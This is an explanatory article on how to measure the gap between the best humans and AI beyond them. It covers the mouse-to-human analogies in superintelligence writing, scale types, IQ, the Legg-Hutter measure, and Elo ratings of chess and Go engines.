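# How large a single step in skill can be: animals, children, chess masters and AI beyond the best humans

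## What does it mean to say a machine could be as far above us as we are above a mouse?

To explain how capable artificial intelligence (AI) might become, writers on the subject often suggest that a future machine could be as far above the best human thinker as a human is above a mouse, an adult above a child, or a chess grandmaster above a club player. Each comparison takes the difference between two levels of ability (a step in skill, or a step for short) and adds another step of the same size above the best human. Philosophers and forecasters use such comparisons to argue about superintelligence, the usual name for AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Authors differ on how much better it has to be.

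The idea of a machine far more intelligent than people is older than the comparison with mice. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the basic argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Later writers call this process an intelligence explosion, or a singularity. Good did not say how far such a machine would surpass us, and the best-known attempts to do so date from 2008 to 2015.

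### Four statements of the claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, makes this comparison in *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 blog post later included in a book. He draws a line from "Village Idiot" to "Einstein" and calls it a parochial picture of intelligence. He then draws a longer line, on which mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end and the line continues to the right. Another diagram shows a view he rejects, which Carl Shulman had noticed among some academics, with mouse, chimp, village idiot, average human, college professor, "transhuman" and Einstein at even intervals.

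Yudkowsky places the humans close together on his line because their brains have the same parts. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ by at most some minor genetic "engine tweaks", whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either. Distance on the line therefore represents difference in brain design, which need not match difference in ability, as some readers soon objected. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had already seen the diagram at a 2006 conference and told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed this to a cultural gap, since he had grown up on science fiction and expected to find a Jupiter Brain (a computer the size of a planet) at that end. He conceded that his expectation was "the logical fallacy of generalization from fictional evidence".

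Chalmers uses the mouse to define superintelligence. He calls a machine "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the cleverest human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, if it is of "far greater than human level". He suggests that "far greater" could mean at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He introduces this measure with the word "say", so he meant it loosely. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later response to commentators, he defines superintelligence as far above human levels and leaves the mouse out of the definition.

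Even a loose definition of superintelligence has to specify whether "as far above us" means an equal difference or an equal ratio. Suppose a mouse scored 1 point on some test and the best human scored 1,000. If we use the difference, superintelligence starts at 1,999 points, about double the best human score, but if we use the ratio, it starts at a million. Chalmers wrote that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He asked only for measures that fit ordinary intuitions well enough.

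The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the comparison in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that the gap between a dull and a clever person may look large to humans, yet "in a less parochial view the two have nearly indistinguishable minds" (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* and on organism.earth). Miles Brundage's review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), traces the point to Yudkowsky. More importantly for machines, it reports that Bostrom thought the difference between the village idiot and Einstein was likely to be smaller than the difference between Einstein and a superintelligence. Bostrom's remark therefore restates Yudkowsky's view and does not independently support it.

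Tim Urban brought the picture to a much wider public on his blog, Wait But Why (2015). He arranged species on a staircase and asked readers to imagine a machine two steps above humans. He called such a machine "only slightly superintelligent", but wrote that its advantage over us would be as vast as our advantage over chimpanzees. A machine near the top of the staircase would be to humans as humans are to ants, and the superintelligence he had in mind was beyond the staircase. Urban also called the gap between chimpanzees and humans tiny. He meant that it is small compared with the whole staircase but enormous in its consequences, though the drawing has no scale to show how high one stair is.

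The human range is the span from an untrained or weak human performer to the best one, and how large it looks depends heavily on how the scale is drawn. On the scale in *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a rat scores 10 points and a chimp 30, while the village idiot gets 60, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Its author invented the scale for illustration and warned in capitals that IQ does not work this way. The order is the same as Yudkowsky's, but the spacing is nearly the reverse, with 140 points between the village idiot and Einstein and only 50 between the rat and the village idiot. The human range takes up most of this scale but only a sliver of Yudkowsky's line, and neither author measured the distances.

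### The argument they share

None of the four authors lays out the reasoning in quite this form, but all of them rely on something close to it:

Premise 1: A single scale can hold the abilities of mice, people and machines.

Premise 2: The steps between familiar points on that scale are large.

Premise 3: The best human is not near the top of the scale.

Premise 4: Machines can go on climbing past the best human.

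Conclusion: A machine could come to stand above the best human by a step as large as the familiar ones.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises as stated. It also requires that skill can exceed the best human's by as much as ours exceeds a mouse's, and that machines can reach that level. Someone could accept that machines will surpass the best human at everything and still deny that they will ever do so by that much.

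Evidence on whether a single scale of intelligence exists comes mainly from psychology. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many researchers sum this up as general intelligence, or *g*. Chalmers notes that critics regard *g* as a statistical artefact, and that a pattern found among humans need not extend to animals or machines. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, holds that "intelligence" is just a name for being better at many mental tasks because of many good mental modules. Chalmers says his argument can do without intelligence if some specific capacity, such as programming, helps its owner build systems with more of that capacity, and if other abilities that people care about rise along with it. That may save the case for an intelligence explosion, but it does less to support the mouse comparison, because a mouse cannot program at all and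 so we cannot measure a gap in programming skill between mice and humans for a machine to match.

We can directly measure how large familiar steps in skill are, and there is plenty of data from games between strong and weak players, tests of children at different ages, and experiments in which animals and people attempt the same task.

Headroom is how far performance could improve beyond the best human. Where a machine already beats every human at a task, the headroom is at least as large as the machine's lead. For other tasks, the arguments for headroom are indirect, and most concern evolution. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to come close to an upper bound on intelligence so recently. Bostrom, in Brundage's summary, regards humans as the dumbest animals capable of building a global community. In an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky writes that human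 brains are adapted for hunting deer and arguing over the meat, and need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. He also calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, a person awake for 16 hours a day has time for 5,760 in a 30-day month. The arithmetic is correct, but it ignores the possibility that one insight has to wait for an experiment or for another insight.

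These arguments make it likely that there is some room above human intelligence, but they don't establish how much. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, suggested in a passage quoted by Brundage that AI might hit a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity that human intelligence may face as well. He thought this could explain why whales and elephants, whose brains are bigger than ours, are not superintelligent. He offered this as a guess and said that nobody yet knew enough to do better.

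The premise that machines can keep getting more intelligent has the most explicit argument. Chalmers starts from the first machine more intelligent than its makers and calls the difference δ. If that machine can build a successor that surpasses it by at least δ, and each successor can do the same, enough generations lead to superintelligence. He treats δ as a ratio so that the increases don't shrink to nothing, and he defines superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, for example 100 times. If each generation were 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th would pass that mark.

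The argument then depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He names diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to it. If a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5, and so on, halving every time, the gains never compound to more than about 21 percent, far short of the gap between a mouse and a human. Chalmers still finds proportionality plausible. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that Chalmers and Bostrom both rely on growth assumptions without enough support. Records of how AI has improved, and of how hard each further gain has been, bear on this dispute more directly than any comparison between species.

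### Size, time and consequences

People who use these comparisons tend to mix up three questions: how large a step is, how long AI takes to make it, and what it lets the more skilled side achieve.

The size of a step in skill does not determine how long AI will take to cross it. Bostrom's formula makes the rate of improvement equal to the effort that goes into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it, and neither term refers to the distance between a mouse and a human. Urban, on Wait But Why, nevertheless gives a timetable for climbing his staircase. A machine might need years to rise one stair from the chimpanzee's, hours per stair once it is two above humans, and by ten above might be climbing four stairs every second. His reason is that smarter machines improve themselves faster, which is the proportionality thesis again. The AI experts in the survey he cites were much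 more cautious. In 2013 Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked them how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI, and the median answer gave it a 10 percent chance within two years and a 75 percent chance within thirty.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses the timing mathematically. It concludes that growth to infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent models borrowed from economics suggest, though growth can be faster than exponential without going that far. Much depends on how long it takes for better AI to improve AI research and for that research to produce better AI.

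Urban separates speed of thought from quality of thought more carefully. He points out that a human-like mind running a million times faster would do a decade's thinking in about five minutes. But he thinks a chimpanzee sped up thousands of times could never assemble an intricate model with custom tools.

The same advantage in ability can have very different consequences in different settings. Chalmers gives an example in which a small difference has a large effect. He says the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued the opposite case in a review of Bostrom's book, excerpted in the discussion post *Superintelligence 8*. Bostrom had attributed humanity's spectacular gain in physical power to a fairly small increase in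 brain size and complexity. Davis answered that the much larger increase before humans appeared had brought no such gain. If he is right, the same increase in brain size can add almost no power or a great deal, depending on what is already in place, so the size of a step is a poor guide to the power it brings.

Urban claims that people could never comprehend what a machine two stairs above them was doing, just as a chimpanzee cannot grasp that humans built a skyscraper. Magnus Vinding (2020) disputes this analogy in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. Chimpanzees have hardly any understanding of human politics and science, whereas people have concepts from physics, computing, game theory and evolutionary theory that would apply to any future intelligence. This answers the claim that people could understand nothing about such a machine, but understanding it would not necessarily let them compete with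 it, since a beginner at chess may know all the rules and still lose every game.

### Some terms for measuring people and machines

Much of the evidence on steps compares people with one another, and statisticians describe such differences in standard deviations (SDs). The SD measures how widely scores spread around their average. If five people solve 44, 48, 50, 52 and 56 puzzles in an hour, their average is 50. The squares of their distances from that average are 36, 4, 0, 4 and 36. Those squares average 16, and the SD is the square root of 16, which is 4. Someone who solves 58 puzzles is therefore two SDs above the average. In a large group whose scores follow the bell curve, about 2 people in 100 score at least two SDs above the average, and about 1 in 740 scores at least three SDs above it, which here means 62 puzzles or more.

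An SD therefore shows where a person stands within a particular group, but not how much better their work is. If the five had solved 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 puzzles, the SD would still be 4, but someone two SDs above the average would solve 80 percent more puzzles than the average, compared with 16 percent more in the first group.

The median is the middle value, with half the group above it and half below. It can be far from the average when a few people do much more than the rest. If five researchers publish 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 papers, the median is 3 and the average is 10. Some forecasts, including the 2025 scenario AI 2027, use the gap between the median professional and the best one as a unit for measuring steps beyond the best.

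A lognormal distribution is a common way to describe lopsided output like this. The logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, so each SD multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount. If the median researcher produces 4 papers and the factor is 2, a researcher one SD up produces 8, two SDs up 16, and three SDs up 32.

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system, and effective compute multiplies it by the gains from better algorithms. If a developer gets ten times as much computing power, and software that needs a third of the calculation for the same result, its effective compute grows thirtyfold. Effective compute measures what goes into a system, so researchers have to find out for each task how much skill a thirtyfold increase adds.

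## In what units can a step in skill be measured?

Whether one step in skill is as large as another depends on the scale, and many scales can only rank things. The Harvard psychologist Stevens gave the usual account of the difference after a British committee had argued for seven years about whether anyone could measure a sensation such as loudness. His *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales by how much one can change their numbers without losing the information they record.

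On a rank scale, which Stevens called ordinal, only the order matters. Geologists who rank three minerals by hardness could label them 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 50 and 51, and the labels would carry the same information. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 20 to 30, and the same readings in Fahrenheit, 50, 68 and 86, are also evenly spaced. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10, because the zero is a convention, and in Fahrenheit the ratio between the same two temperatures is different. Ratios make sense only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as length, weight and counts do.

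Stevens gave a test for telling scales apart. If adding a constant to every number leaves the numbers just as useful, the scale is not a ratio scale. If squaring them does, it is not an interval scale either. "Smarter than us" needs only a rank scale, "as far above us as we are above a mouse" needs at least an interval scale, and "ten times as intelligent" needs a ratio scale. Chalmers admits that a rescaled measure of intelligence could defeat his argument. This matters because intelligence may have only a rank scale.

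### What an IQ score records

IQ was originally a quotient. According to *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children*, the German psychologist William Stern proposed in 1912 to divide a child's mental age by their actual age. An eight-year-old who did as well as a typical ten-year-old would score 10/8, or 125 percent. Later tests instead compare a person with others and place the result on a bell curve with an average of 100 and an SD of 15, or occasionally 16 or 24.

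A modern IQ score therefore gives a person's rank in a population. On a test with an SD of 15, about 2 people in 100 score 130 or higher, and a person with that score would get 148 on a test with an SD of 24. *Superintelligence FAQ* gave Einstein an IQ of 200 for illustration. About 1 person in 76 billion would score that high on the first kind of test, and about 1 in 65,000 on the second. Someone "ten times as intelligent" as the average would need a score of 1,000, which is 60 SDs above it. On a bell curve, the odds of such a score are one in a number with nearly 800 digits, so the phrase describes no possible member of a population, and it is no measure of what such a mind could do.

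Psychologists who study intelligence have made the same complaint. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, objected to research that treats test points as if they were inches, litres or grams. *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, a paper on diagnosing learning disabilities, argues that the scores are at best ordinal, so the difference in ability between 70 and 85 need not equal that between 115 and 130. Stevens was less sure. In 1946 he described intelligence tests as rank scales that try to approximate interval scales, and a later table of his, reprinted in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists "standard scores" (scores in SDs from the average) under interval scales with a question mark.

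Some statisticians reject Stevens's scale types as a guide to practice. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complained that people who relied on them ignored both old criticisms and newer methods of data analysis. Stevens himself saw no point in outlawing averages of rank data, since they often gave useful results. But psychologists can check an average of IQ scores against school results or job performance, because they have people at every level to compare. No such check exists for a machine far above everyone, so the choice of scale determines how large a step in its skill appears to be.

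### Four solvers and three answers

Suppose four people attempt the same 100 problems and get 80, 90, 95 and 99 right. We can measure the three steps between their scores in percentage points, errors or log-odds. The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, which gives 4, 9, 19 and 99. The log-odds are the natural logarithms of the odds, or 1.39, 2.20, 2.94 and 4.60.

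| Step | Gain in percentage points | Errors fall by a factor of | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 90 percent | 10 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 90 to 95 percent | 5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 95 to 99 percent | 4 | 5 | 1.65 |

The first step is the largest in percentage points, and the last is the smallest. Measured by the proportional reduction in errors, the first two steps are equal and the last is much larger. The last step is also the largest in log-odds, but the middle one is the smallest. All three measures are correct, and the choice between them depends on what the answers are for. A student who collects marks gains most from the first step, while a hospital that pays for every wrong dose gains most, in proportion, from the last.

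The choice of unit matters even more above the best solver. No one can score 10 points above 99 percent, but adding another 0.81 in log-odds takes the best solver from 99 percent to about 99.55. So on the same test, it can be impossible in points but easy in log-odds for a machine to be as far above the best human as the best human is above the average.

The mix of problems also affects how large the steps appear. If the examiner adds 100 easy problems that all four get right, their scores become 90, 95, 97.5 and 99.5 percent. The steps in points shrink by half, although nobody's ability has changed. The errors still fall by factors of 2, 2 and 5, and the steps in log-odds shrink only slightly. Partly for reasons like these, psychologists who test children use the Rasch scale, which is built on log-odds.

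### Five units in the debate

Arguments about AI beyond the best human rely on five main units, some of which combine well and some of which conflict.

**Place in a population** is measured in percentiles, SDs or IQ. It works for any skill on which we can rank people, even one with no natural measure, such as diplomacy, and it shows how rare a performer is. But it doesn't show how much better the performer's work is, as we saw with the puzzle scores, and it changes with the group, since the strongest player in a chess club may be weak among professionals. The scale also ends at the best human. If a skill follows the bell curve, the best of 8 billion people stands about 6.3 SDs above the average. A machine that beats that person ranks first, however large its lead, and a forecaster who measures the lead in SDs has to assume that the curve continues beyond any real person.

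Chess and Go players use the **chance of winning**, from which they calculate Elo ratings. This unit needs only results between players, so it works for machines as well as people. However, it depends on the rules of the contest as well as on skill. A player who wins 60 percent of single games will win a best-of-three match 65 percent of the time and a best-of-101 match about 98 percent of the time, with no change in skill. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, so even a perfect machine has no lead over a careful adult. A winning record also doesn't show whether the ability is useful outside the game.

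**Multiples of output** come closest to what people usually mean by "ten times better". Finished programs, solved problems and published papers are counts, and counts form a ratio scale. But the multiple depends on which output we count. The best of the four solvers gets only 24 percent more problems right than the weakest. If a useful product requires 20 right answers in a row, and each answer is independent, the weakest solver succeeds in about 1 attempt in 87 and the best in about 82 in 100, roughly 71 times as often. A multiple of output also treats ten ordinary researchers as equal to one who does ten times as much, which is fair for routine work but doubtful for a proof that none of the ten would find.

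The **time or compute needed to cross a gap** can be measured in hours of practice for a person, or in years of progress and effective compute for AI. Because hours and calculations are physical quantities, they allow comparisons between tasks as different as chess and translation. But they measure how much a particular learner needs to take the step, and that amount falls as methods improve. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that the compute needed to match a famous 2012 image-recognition system has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, the same step takes 243 times less compute after five years, though its size in accuracy is unchanged.

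The last unit is the **set of tasks that become possible**, meaning those the stronger performer can do and the weaker cannot, however long it tries. Urban's example is a sped-up chimpanzee that could never assemble an intricate model, and the mouse comparison probably gets most of its force from the same kind of difference. No multiple of output can express such differences. But nobody can count the tasks without deciding whether, for example, arithmetic is one task or a million. One performer's set also doesn't always contain the other's. If one system can do tasks 1, 2 and 3 and another can do 1, 2 and 4, neither ranks above the other.

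### The objection that intelligence is not one quantity

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think that this last difficulty affects intelligence as a whole. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and very badly with others. To measure intelligence with one number, someone has to divide the goals and environments into types and give each type a weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that every such scheme is arbitrary. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they say, an equally plausible model will give it a very different number.

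They call human intelligence "familiar" and machine intelligence "strange". A strange intelligence is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, and may show both great insight and errors that few people would make within a single task. They point out that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests without matching people overall. They are equally critical of people who dismiss AI for its odd mistakes. A classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people have blind spots too, as optical illusions show.

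In *Beyond the Flynn Effect*, a lecture on the rise in IQ scores across generations, Flynn noted that at any one time people who do well on one part of a test tend to do well on the others, a pattern called *g*, but that scores on the parts rose independently over time. If one number fails to describe the difference between grandparents and grandchildren, there is little reason to expect it to describe the difference between people and machines.

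The objection undermines claims about how much better a machine is than a person, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence in the sense of being better at nearly everything. Suppose a person scores 4 on one ability and 8 on another. A machine that scores 10 and 3 is ahead by 6.5 to 6 if the abilities have equal weight, but behind by 5.8 to 6.4 if the weights are 40 and 60 percent. A machine that scores 8 and 9 is ahead under any weighting, but the size of its lead still depends on the weights. The lead is 3.7 points if the first ability has 90 percent of the weight and 1.3 if it has 10 percent, almost a threefold difference.

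Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as machines are built differently from us. This part of their case is weaker, because a machine with a different design will probably make different mistakes but can still make fewer than people do on every task they care about.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Two computer scientists had already tried to put every possible agent on one line. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." That is very nearly the definition Chilson and Schwitzgebel use. Legg and Hutter then turned it into a formula:

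Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads come up when two coins are tossed, and a right guess earns a reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. The sum of the weighted rewards over all environments in E is Υ (the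 Greek letter upsilon), the agent's universal intelligence.

Three environments are enough to show how the sum works. If their shortest programs are 2, 3 and 5 bits long, their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A's expected rewards are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and agent B's are 0.6, 0.6 and 1. A scores 0.328 and B scores 0.256, so A is more intelligent by this measure, although B gets the maximum reward in the most complex environment.

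Because every agent gets a single number that doesn't depend on how others perform, any two agents can be compared. Legg and Hutter worked out the order of several. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low because it can only play chess, and a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward beats it. Programs that remember more or look further ahead do better. AIXI, an ideal agent Hutter had defined earlier, comes top. It weighs every possible environment and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter did not know where to put humans, but suggested that people, whose brains are specialised for human senses, might not score much higher than some learning programs.

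The score also has a ceiling, because no agent can beat AIXI and even AIXI scores less than 1. If a human scored more than half of AIXI's total, no machine could score twice as much as a human. On this measure, whether a machine could exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice would depend on how high humans already score, which nobody can calculate.

No program can compute K for every environment, so Υ is not computable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a practical approximation using a simple reference machine and reported sensible rankings. But such an approximation can test only a finite sample of environments.

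The weights are the deeper problem because they depend on the reference machine. In the toy example, if another machine needs 2 bits to describe the third environment and 5 to describe the first, agent A scores 0.153 and B scores 0.344, which reverses their order. Changing the machine alters the length of any shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

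In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how badly the choice of weighting can distort Hutter's own measure. They described an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to full reward forever or to none, and a weighting that gives this environment 99.9 percent of the total. Any agent that happens to make the right first move scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001. They used similar constructions to show that, with a suitable machine, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes, and that AIXI can score close to zero. They called the measure "entirely subjective".

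Defenders can reply that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agreed that their examples were unnatural, but reported that an earlier attempt to define a natural machine had failed. Their proofs show that the formula alone doesn't determine the ranking, but not how often reasonable choices of machine would produce different rankings.

The preference for simple environments is also disputed. Legg and Hutter based it on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting simple ones more heavily. *Intelligence via ultrafilters*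 (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. An agent that was far better than any human at very complex problems, and only as good at simple ones, would score hardly any higher than a human.

In the DeepMind report, Legg, Hutter, Genewein and colleagues still use the measure to picture a continuum from human-level AI to superintelligence, though they add that this use is "not literal".

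## How wide is the range of skill in chess and Go, and how much of it lies above the best human?

Nobody can calculate a universal score for a person or a mouse, but chess players have had a number for their strength for more than sixty years. Arpad Elo designed the rating system that bears his name, and the US chess federation adopted it in 1960, according to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012). If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player should expect to score E points per game, where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0:

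E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 Elo points raises it to 0.76, 400 points to 0.91, and 800 points to 0.99. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so Elo points are log-odds, like those of the four solvers, in a different unit. Elo is therefore an interval scale as a measure of results.

### From a beginner to the record

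A chess beginner has a rating of roughly 800. That figure is uncertain, and *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a chess program, puts a beginner who knows the rules at about 1,000 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. An average club player has about 1,500 and a player of national standard more than 2,000. The grandmaster title requires 2,500, which in 2015 put a player in the top 0.68 percent of rated tournament players. The highest rating any human has reached is 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen achieved in 2014.

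A beginner rated 800 is 2,082 points below Carlsen's peak of 2,882, or 10.4 steps of 200. Starting from 1,000 gives 9.4 steps. The formula implies that the 800-rated beginner would score one point in about 160,000 games against Carlsen at that peak. Nobody has checked this directly. The estimate comes from linking many smaller gaps between players who do play each other.

Large rating gaps cause problems even in the official chess system. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's leading players, had been gaining 0.8 points for every win over an opponent more than 400 points below him, because FIDE treated any wider gap as one of 400. FIDE introduced a special rule in late 2025 to stop this, as *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025) describes. Soon afterwards Nakamura scored 5.5 out of 6 at a festival in Canada and lost 3.4 points. At a gap of 800 points the formula expects 5.94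 out of 6, so a single draw was enough to lower his rating.

Each step is defined by the same difference in results, but it may not reflect the same difference in quality of play. The blog post *should these quantities be linear* (2023) compares ratings with move quality, measured by how often a player picks the computer's first choice and how much value the player's other moves lose. In data up to 2019, both measures followed a straight line from 1,600 to 2,700. With more games, from players rated as low as 1,000 and as high as 2,800, the line bent at the ends. The post concludes that ratings under 2,000 had become stretched, largely because of rating policy. Six of the ten steps lie below 2,000, so the count may exaggerate how much skill the lower part of the range covers.

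Near the top of the Elo scale, each 100-point rise also cuts the number of players by a larger factor than the last. FIDE's list for January 2008, quoted in *Genetic Algorithms for Mentor-Assisted Evaluation Function Optimization* (2017), had 2,037 players between 2,400 and 2,499, 577 in the next hundred points, 141 in the next and 24 between 2,700 and 2,799. The successive factors were 3.5, 4.1 and 5.9. In January 2026 the hundredth-best player in the world was rated 2,628, according to *Abdusattorov Bounces Back In January 2026 FIDE Ratings* (2026), little more than one step below Carlsen's record.

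### The programs above the record

After decades of work, the best chess programs, or engines, had overtaken the best human players by the early 2000s. Estimates of their current lead vary between rating lists, and the table uses three. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates versions of Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, in games of different lengths. CCRL (2026) is the blitz, or fast chess, list from the Computer Chess Rating Lists, which a group of volunteers runs. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives the same group's ratings for Fischer Random, a form of chess in which the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order.

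| Engine and list | Rating | Points above 2,882 | Steps of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 18, short games | 3,553 | 671 | 3.4 |
| Stockfish 18, very long games | 3,665 | 783 | 3.9 |
| Stockfish 17.1, blitz | 3,792 | 910 | 4.6 |
| Reckless 0.9.0, Fischer Random | 4,101 | 1,219 | 6.1 |

Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, is up to 44 points stronger than version 18, according to its announcement. That gain is less than a quarter of a step.

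On these lists, the best engines are three to six steps above the best human, compared with ten steps from a beginner to the best human. But subtracting a human's rating from an engine's is not strictly valid. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. Ratings are meaningful only within a pool of players who play one another, and *Giraffe* noted that there were too few games between engines and officially rated humans to connect the two pools accurately.

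The people who compile engine lists have tried to connect engine ratings to human ones. According to the forum thread *Real engine ELO*, the Swedish list SSDF adjusted its ratings several times in its early years to match human ratings, lowering them by 49 points in 1985 alone. A contributor to another thread, *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, found that two respected lists differed by perhaps 200 to 250 points for most engines at the level of strong amateurs, and attributed the gap to the lists' statistical methods. Stockfish 18 is rated 4,093 on the Fischer Random list that Banks reports and 3,829 on the group's list for Chess324, another variant, so the same program's ratings differ by 264 points, which is more than a step.

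One rule of thumb, posted in *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, multiplies a CCRL rating by 0.70 and adds 840. This converts the 3,792 in the table to 3,494 and reduces the lead over Carlsen's record from 4.6 steps to 3.1. The rule is based on little data, particularly at the top, but it allows for the plausible idea that a 200-point gap between engines may reflect a smaller difference in skill than the same gap between people.

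Poor testing can produce much larger errors. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, had AI coding agents write chess engines in 17 programming languages. The ratings the agents estimated from their own tests were 200 to 1,100 points higher than those from the researchers' tournament. The agents had played too few games against each opponent and had played them too fast.

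A long match between a top engine and a top player would settle much of the uncertainty about the size of the engine's lead. The human should draw about one game in 46 if the lead is 783 points, but only about one in 560 if it is 1,219. In its 2020 announcement of version 11, the Stockfish team estimated that the engine could play level with the human champion on a thousandth of his thinking time, but nobody has played such a match.

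### Why draws shrink the gaps at the top

Most games between two very strong engines end in draws, and each draw pulls the score towards one half. In Schröder's *Diary STC rating list*, a January 2026 version of Stockfish played 27,000 games against other engines. It won 8,937, lost 1,358 and drew 16,705, for a score of 64 percent, which corresponds to a lead of 100 points. If we leave out the draws, it won 87 percent of the remaining games, which corresponds to a lead of 327 points.

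In a 2024 discussion started by Ani Barua, *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?*, Banks made the general point that the top engines search so deeply that it is hard for one to beat another, which compresses their ratings, as happens among top humans. If 98 percent of games are drawn, even an engine that wins all the others scores only 51 percent, a lead of 7 points. To avoid this, some testers start from openings that strongly favour one side, which produces more wins and larger rating gaps, but CCRL uses balanced openings. The best engine's measured lead therefore depends partly on how much the starting positions favour one side.

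The machine's moves may go on improving while its results hardly change, so how much better it is at chess depends on which of the two we measure. Someone who cares about winning would say there is little left to gain, but someone who uses engines to analyse difficult positions might disagree.

### Go in stones and in points

Go players had a unit of skill long before Elo. They rank amateurs in kyu, which count down from about 30 for a beginner to 1, and then in dan, which count up from 1 to about 7. In principle, one rank is worth one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places on the board before the game. The strongest amateurs are therefore about 36 stones above a beginner. Professionals have their own dan ranks, from 1 to 9, which are much closer together.

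For years Go programs were stuck at the level of strong amateurs. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1, and a year later it beat the champion Ke Jie. According to Aske Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020), experts had thought that level was at least ten years away.

In its 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself, DeepMind rated four versions of AlphaGo on one Elo scale. The version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 was rated 3,144, the version that beat Lee 3,739, a later one called Master 4,858, and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. AlphaGo Zero was therefore 1,446 points, or 7.2 steps, above a program that had already beaten one of the best humans. Under the Elo formula, that gap means odds of about 4,000 to 1. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games the two programs played, but a program with a lead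 of only 800 points would do the same more than a third of the time, so the 1,446-point estimate depends on chains of results through other programs.

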